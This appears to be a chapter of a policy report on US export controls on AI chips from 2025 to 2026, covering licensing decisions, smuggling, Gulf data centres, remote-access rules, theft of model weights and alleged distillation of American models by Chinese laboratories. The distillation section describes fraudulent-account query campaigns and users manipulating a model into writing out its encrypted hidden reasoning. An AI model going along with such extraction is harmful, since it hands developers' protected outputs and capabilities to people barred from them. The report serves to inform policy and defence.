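Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" that would control ordinary technology and weaken American competitiveness. Oracle, which rents out computing around the world, argued that the caps would hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors. The argument about foreign competitors had some merit, though both companies had a lot of money at stake. In January 2025 Chinese firms could barely supply enough good AI chips for their own country, so the caps would have done the United States little harm at first. But a government planning data centres for the next decade might still decide to develop a second supplier, as Europe had done with satellite navigation.

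Allies objected that only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, although goods move freely across the bloc. Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine, had the same basic cap as countries with close ties to China. Critics also objected that BIS had issued a long, complicated rule in the administration's last week, although it gave companies 120 days to comment before most of the rule would bind them.

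Anthropic supported the rule but later asked for a lower limit on small orders that needed no license, because it thought smugglers could exploit them. It sold access to models rather than chips, so the rule threatened its revenue much less than Nvidia's. Exporters never had to comply with the new requirements, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that BIS would rescind the rule and not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

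## Selling AI chips under conditions, 2025–2026

The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the text in its regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters had to guess which parts still applied. A year after the announcement, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia still needed a licence for advanced chips, because that requirement dated from 2023 and the Diffusion Rule had only moved it to another section. In March 2026 the Commerce Department proposed a new system of tiered licences, then withdrew it little more than a week later after the American AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access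 to remote AI servers*. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In the meantime, the administration made separate decisions about particular chips and particular buyers.

### The H20 and the 15 percent share

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to fall just under the 2023 limits. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

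The administration reversed its decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said on television that America should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack" while withholding its best chips. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China.

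The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. The companies had the most obvious right to sue, but they had agreed to pay and so had little reason to challenge the arrangement.

Critics asked how a chip could be too dangerous to sell in April and acceptable in August for a 15 percent share. Alekseev and Lin's tax formula offers a possible answer, since it treats a sale to a rival as something to tax rather than ban. With their figures for chips and ε = 2, the right tax is 15 percent if w, the weight on winning a conflict, is 2, and 25 percent if w is 3. Nobody in the administration published such a calculation. The formula assumes that harm rises a little with each extra chip, so it works badly if one large sale would let the buyer train a dangerous model that it otherwise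 couldn't.

The H20 produced little revenue to share. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the chip, which Nvidia denied building, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15 percent share would be about $7.5 million.

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the sales. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory, and nearly seven times the computing power of the H20.

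| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | US policy on sales to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8.0 | Normally refused |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (announced specifications) | about 8,000 | 1.6 | Made in China |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product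 as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

That volume limit still leaves room for large exports. As a hypothetical example, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ask to send 500,000 to China. Those would have more computing power than all the 950PR chips that Huawei plans to make in 2026.

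An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment inside the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The government could therefore collect its share as an import duty, which the Constitution allows.

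### What reached China

Beijing then became the main obstacle. Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents in January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July Washington had licensed a wider group of buyers, but that deliveries remained negligible. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that month that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

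The Chinese government was by then relaxing its position. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply for H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, and the national total might stay below 200,000. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

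ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland and told them they could send it to Hong Kong. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* notes that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run most of the licensed chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

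At an assumed $30,000 each, those 20,000 chips would have brought in $600 million, and the Treasury's 25% share would have been $150 million. In November, Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

### The case for selling

Nvidia and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that selling chips keeps the buyer dependent on the seller. Most AI developers write programs that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. Moving to another chip means rewriting and retesting that code, so a developer who starts with Nvidia usually stays. On this view, a ban would protect Huawei from competition in China, and Chinese developers who had to use its chips would find the faults in its software and help fix them. Huawei could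 then sell a much better product in Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

The second part of the argument is that chip sales fund research. A company spends billions designing a generation of chips before it sells any, and every customer helps pay for the next design. If the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated, refusing to sell there means giving up a great deal of research money and letting some of it go to Huawei.

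Defenders of the policy also point out that the United States sells China older chips. H200s are a generation or more behind the chips American laboratories use, and buying them may weaken a Chinese laboratory's reason to invest in a Chinese alternative. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years while Chinese companies built substitutes. Selling China older chips is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

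### The case for refusing

Opponents answer that China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity but lacks advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. More computing power lets a laboratory train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users at once, including military ones.

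Chris McGuire worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations. In December 2025 he estimated that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei's total output of AI computing power would be about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia is improving faster and Huawei's suppliers cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. On these figures, foreign availability is low, and an Nvidia sale gives China computing power it could not otherwise get for years.

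Opponents also doubt that China will stay dependent on American chips. The Chinese government has wanted its own chip industry since long before 2022, and Chinese AI companies could use American chips to stay competitive until they switch to domestic ones. Opponents argue that the sales would therefore help these companies during the years when they are weakest.

### Testing the two theories

The two sides mostly disagree about whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. An Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei if Huawei is short of customers, but only adds to China's total computing power if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes.

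Evidence from 2026 suggests that China is short of chips. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee that April, identifies the capacity to make advanced chips as China's main near-term bottleneck. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so they pass each wafer through older ones several times, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000 chips. At 8,000 TPP each, Huawei's 950PRs would have about as much computing power as 380,000 H200s. Beijing's possible quota of 200,000 H200s would therefore provide more than half as much computing power as Huawei's planned output of 950PRs. The controls on chipmaking machines keep Huawei's output down, which is a reason to think they matter more than the controls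 on finished chips.

But Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share. Chan cites an IDC estimate that they took 41 percent of their home market in 2025, with Huawei accounting for about half of that share. Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. Huawei joins hundreds of its weaker chips into one large system, which uses more electricity but narrows the performance gap. It has also made its 950PR chip more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software, so switching from Nvidia is becoming easier. Chan thinks that American controls, including those from Trump's first term, pushed the Chinese government to prioritize self-sufficiency and may speed up the growth of China's chip industry in the medium and long run.

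China's response is hard to square with the dependence theory. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials rationed both to protect their chipmakers. Lutnick's plan needed the Chinese government to let its developers become dependent on these chips, and the government seems to have understood that. The rationing does suggest that the government thinks Nvidia's chips would take sales from Chinese ones, as Nvidia says. Its decision to let some in anyway suggests that Chinese AI companies badly needed them.

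The argument about research money looks weakest, at least for Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, with very little coming from China. Its operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion. It returned three times that amount, $28.1 billion, to shareholders, so it is not short of money for research. The argument may hold for chip-equipment makers, which have lower profit margins and depend more on Chinese customers, and it could hold for Nvidia if the AI boom ended.

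Chinese models are a less direct test of the controls. In April 2026 Chan put them several months or more behind the best American ones. Supporters of controls can cite the gap's persistence and opponents its small size after more than three years, but neither side can say how large it would have been without controls. Chinese laboratories are also short of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. Chinese laboratories have also smuggled chips, rented them abroad and copied American models through distillation, which the next section covers, so the published controls overstate what China has been denied.

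The shortage has pushed Chinese engineers to build models that need less computation and memory. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only part of its network for each piece of text. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek later developed *sparse attention*, in which the model compares each word with a selection of the earlier text instead of all of it. Several Chinese companies also store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed by three quarters but somewhat reduces quality.

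These efficiency gains weaken the controls less than they seem to, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American laboratories can use those methods on far more chips. But efficiency defeats a control if the buyer only needs a fixed level of ability, such as a model good enough to find flaws in a hospital's software. Chip controls are therefore better suited to preserving a lead than to preventing a particular misuse.

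Chan concludes that the controls have slowed China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run. That seems right, and it is partly consistent with both theories. The value of the delay depends on how the United States uses it and on whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the decade after.

### Smuggling

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on resale listings, court records and interviews. Their middle estimate, 140,000, is seven times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had lawfully received by August 2026. The Financial Times separately found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months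 after the H20 ban. Sacks once argued that smuggling was a minor problem because an AI server rack is about eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so an inspector can easily count them.

Smugglers mostly buy chips lawfully and then lie about where the chips are going. A front company in a country with looser rules orders servers for a data centre that may barely exist, and a freight forwarder relabels them and ships them on. In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors said the defendants used a supposed property company as a front and sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

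On the day Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Defence lawyers in later cases will presumably mention that the government now licenses H200 sales, though a licence comes with checks on the buyer that smugglers avoid.

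In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its co-founders, over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that much of the equipment went on to China and that the conspirators set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If that is true, inspectors can't rule out diversion just by counting racks. Tom's Hardware reports that authorities in Taiwan also detained an Nvidia employee in July 2026 on suspicion of falsifying documents.

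The largest disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought chips from Nvidia. According to reports cited in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals between the two companies, and some of the chips may have gone to China.

If Megaspeed or its customers sent chips to China without a licence, that was diversion. But until November 2026 a Singapore company could lawfully keep the same chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese laboratory, which would give the laboratory much the same ability to train a model as having the chips in China.

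### The Gulf data centres

The Gulf states wanted more chips than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed them, and Trump's visit in May 2025 produced the outlines of several deals. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 and American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia planned a data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. A preliminary agreement reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. If those chips were all B200s, one year's imports would have about 23 times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a middle-tier country over three years. Saudi Arabia set up a state company, Humain, with similar plans.

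Washington approved shipments more slowly. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The Emirati government had promised to invest in American data centres in return.

Supporters say that the deals tie rich, ambitious governments to American technology and keep Huawei out. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment to win investment from Microsoft. The worry is that both Gulf monarchies still trade heavily with China and have their own foreign policies, so the security of the chips depends on their continued goodwill. Having American companies run most of the servers makes it less likely that chips will be secretly diverted, but it would offer little protection if a hostile government seized the data centers.

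The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 showed that data centres in the Gulf were vulnerable to attack. Amazon reported in March that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Licensing officials had focused more on whether a host government would pass chips on than on whether it could defend them.

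The destruction of chips is a smaller security loss than their diversion, because destroyed chips can't help another country's army. But a data centre on the scale of the Abu Dhabi campus would hold a noticeable share of the computing power available to American companies. Iran could threaten it with missiles without invading anyone, and licence conditions about guards and customer checks don't protect against missiles. If American firms come to rely on Gulf computing, the host's insecurity becomes their problem too, whereas the supplier of the F-14s was no worse off when the planes stopped flying.

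### The November 2026 rule

BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion that BIS repeated in 2014. Customers then were probably renting ordinary servers to run websites. By 2026 a Chinese company could rent chips it was forbidden to import and use them to train a leading model.

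The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 controls the chips rather than treating the rental itself as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply "significant" computing to Chinese or other restricted companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, and little more than a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. The total includes "linked" data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one Chinese customer's work across several of them.

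An operator that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers foreign products with only a small share of American parts, which are usually exempt. It restores licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states, and adds requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt, but they still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers. Another part of the rule makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad, as Huawei did when it obtained a large supply of chips from TSMC through an intermediary.

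In an unusual announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. This may show that the White House had little confidence left in the Commerce Department after months of criticism.

The rule is hard to enforce, partly because it depends on what the exporter "knows". A Chinese laboratory can rent computing power through a company in a third country whose real owners are hard to identify, so an exporter may make reasonable checks and still not know who is behind the company. A customer could also rent just under 12 million TPP from each of two unconnected data centres. Splitting the work this way would hamper the training of a large model, which needs fast links between all the chips, but would hardly affect a company that only wanted to run a finished model. BIS also has very few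 people to carry out checks. In 2025 it reportedly had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

Data centre operators could dispute that the rule covers chips already abroad. American regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, and BIS treats taking on large Chinese customers as such a change. An operator could argue that it is still the end user, that the chips are still used to run a data centre, and that BIS said for years that its rules didn't cover renting out computing. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

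### Remote access and tracking bills in Congress

Congress could remove this doubt. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote access directly. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. The annual defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on December 8, and the House could vote on it that week.

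The bill would also ban the export of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) reports that these measures come from the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks had added to the Senate's version in July. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A third measure, the MATCH Act, would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues that Congress should leave all these measures out of a defence bill because they would harm the chip industry.

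The bill's tracking requirements come from the Chip Security Act. A House committee's version from March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose regular inspections or a technical check of the chips' location. Rehman objects that the bill doesn't require surprise inspections, so a company could remove incriminating items before the inspectors arrive.

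A location check would rely on the limited speed of signals. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip to a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply, but to make it arrive sooner would have to extract the key and answer from a machine closer to the server.

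Chip companies opposed the bill, and Nvidia has said that it will not build backdoors or kill switches into its products. But in November 2026 Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking was technically feasible. Tracking would make smuggling harder but would not affect the rental trade, because a customer in Beijing could still rent the use of a chip that is in its approved location in Malaysia.

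## Theft, copying through queries, and resale of closed models, 2023–2026

Chip controls are much less useful if a Chinese laboratory can copy a model that an American company has trained. Developers of *closed models* sell hosted access rather than the weights. But a thief can still take the weights, a rival can train a copy on the model's answers, and a reseller can sell access to people the developer has barred.

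### Stealing the weights

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but the resulting weights fit on a portable drive. The 671 billion weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Copying them over a connection of 100 megabytes per second would take less than two hours. Copying them over six months would require only about 43 kilobytes per second, which is why the Diffusion Rule limited how quickly data could leave a data centre. The developer can't keep the weights offline, because every server that answers customers needs them in memory.

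*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
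| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from national-security agencies. The companies have set lower targets. The standard that Anthropic has applied to its strongest models since May 2025 is roughly level 3. It covers criminals and most insiders, but excludes the most sophisticated insiders and state programmes that single the company out. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it argued that one company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest security requirements.

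The best-known leaks of whole models began when developers gave the weights to someone they trusted, as diversion usually does, and required no foreign spy. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French developer Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model.

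The best-documented theft from an American AI company involved hardware and software secrets rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Google did not notice suspicious uploads until December 2023, by which time Ding had founded an AI company in China.

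Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, and a second indictment in February 2025 set out seven categories of trade secrets, according to NE Herald's *US*. After an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage (theft to benefit a foreign government) and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury deliberated for three hours on January 29, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. These penalties may deter engineers who want to stay in the United States, but they do little about those who leave before anyone notices, and nobody can retrieve what Ding's colleagues in China may have read.

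A company has good reason to keep quiet about a theft, since the news would alarm customers and investors. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had not reached the systems that held the models. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its model.

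A company whose model was stolen would lose part of its lead, and other people would suffer if the thief removed the safeguards and used the model against them. To prevent theft, the company has to give fewer researchers access to the weights, require approvals for those who keep it, and pass up cheap data centres that it can't secure. These measures slow its work while competitors carry on.

### How distillation works

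Distillation does not require breaking into anything. Companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, calling the original the *teacher* and the copy the *student*. A developer collects questions that exercise the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the poor ones. It then trains the student to predict each answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training reduces the average of

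**loss = −ln(p)**

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If the student gave it 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3. If training raises that to 80 percent, the loss drops to about 0.22, and over many examples the student comes to write much as the teacher would.

A closed model can also be used to grade another model's outputs during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and training favours the attempts that score well, so a reliable grader is valuable. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

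A model trained on another model's answers learns more when those answers include the reasoning. From the full working of a mathematics problem, for example, it can learn the method as well as the final number. American companies therefore began to hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, and much of the dispute in 2026 concerned attempts to extract the hidden reasoning.

DeepSeek's research indicates how much distillation can do. In January 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 model. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on a difficult American school mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, without another model's outputs, it scored 47 percent.

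Distillation worked much less well in an earlier experiment. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style, which impressed human raters at first, but gained little factual accuracy. The two results are compatible if the student must already have most of the relevant knowledge and the teacher mainly shows it how to use that knowledge. A laboratory would then still have to pay for its own initial training on an enormous amount of text before distillation could help much.

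Distillation can pass on skills that the queries barely cover, even though it doesn't copy the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, distillation from a frontier model helped a student model towards dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. This is presumably because general reasoning helps with everything. The safeguards did not transfer, and the teacher's developer has no control over whether the student's developer adds its own.

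### The accusations

Accusations that Chinese companies copy American models date to at least January 2025, when David Sacks accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In early 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and collect their answers, according to Just Security. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which does not offer Claude in China. It published the first group in the table in February and the last five rows in September. The June figure comes from a letter to American lawmakers, according to Lawfare.

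| Company accused | Period | Exchanges alleged | Fraudulent accounts alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 23, 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three rows together |
| Moonshot | Before February 23, 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | Before February 23, 2026 | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
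| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one pool |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would double-count. Not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems.

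Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account metadata and tips from other firms. In February it matched some accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't inspect this evidence, though it sounds strong. OpenAI has published even less. It found about 4,000 users sending 16,000 suspicious prompts on July 24 and 25, an average of four each, and attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution. The users had manipulated the model into writing out reasoning that OpenAI had encrypted. OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that nobody broke the encryption itself, and it has since fixed the flaw.

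### Replies and doubts

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper instead quoted a former SenseTime research head, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

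In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had gone public on July 1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 15. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," Xian wrote sarcastically, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Shen also quotes AI experts who objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

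Xian's point shows that Fable can't have been the foundation of K3, but a developer can add distilled answers in the last stage of training, which may take only days. The American government's case also has a timing problem. In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. They allege that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Anthropic didn't release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until late September 2025, months after the original V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions sold under the same names, but they don't say so. They also allege that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 for K3, whereas Anthropic's September account of Moonshot is mostly about the Opus models.

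China's commerce ministry called the September charges groundless, accused Washington of double standards, and promised countermeasures if the US acted on the charges (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Beijing had accused American firms of training on Chinese models' output.

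If the allegations are true, the Chinese laboratories may have gained very different amounts from the copying. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of the number of examples in DeepSeek's own 2025 experiment, so they can hardly account for a leading model. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples in that experiment, enough to matter even if the company discarded most of them.

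American officials have given different assessments of distillation. In April Kratsios argued that the copies fell short of the originals and that their abilities might not last as detection improved, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By September the three agencies were calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. That seems too strong, because the same companies have designed and published new architectures such as DeepSeek's sparse attention. Distillation probably saved them a good deal of money and some months in the later stages of training, but helped much less with the expensive first stage.

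### What the copying would cost

Anthropic's five September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. If all of them used Opus at Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6 ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens), and each had 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, each would cost 6 cents and the total would be about $11 million. Coding sessions are often much longer. At 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, each exchange would cost 20 cents and the total would be $38 million.

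Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was more than doubling each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The exchanges would cost 1 to 4 percent as much as a $1 billion training run. The laboratory still needs a capable model of its own to start from, so it does not save the full difference, but it probably pays well below list price for the exchanges. The three agencies describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and some accounts were paid for with stolen cards.

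The agencies say DeepSeek's claim that V3 cost only $5.6 million to train is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, so it was never the model's full cost.

### Washington's response and the price of defences

In April the White House promised to tell American companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese laboratories much. In September the agencies recommended closer account monitoring, more information sharing, and subtly degrading the answers sent to suspected distillers. The last measure could hurt honest customers, because a start-up that sends thousands of similar questions can look like a distiller. If the AI company wrongly flags it, the start-up gets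 worse answers without being told.

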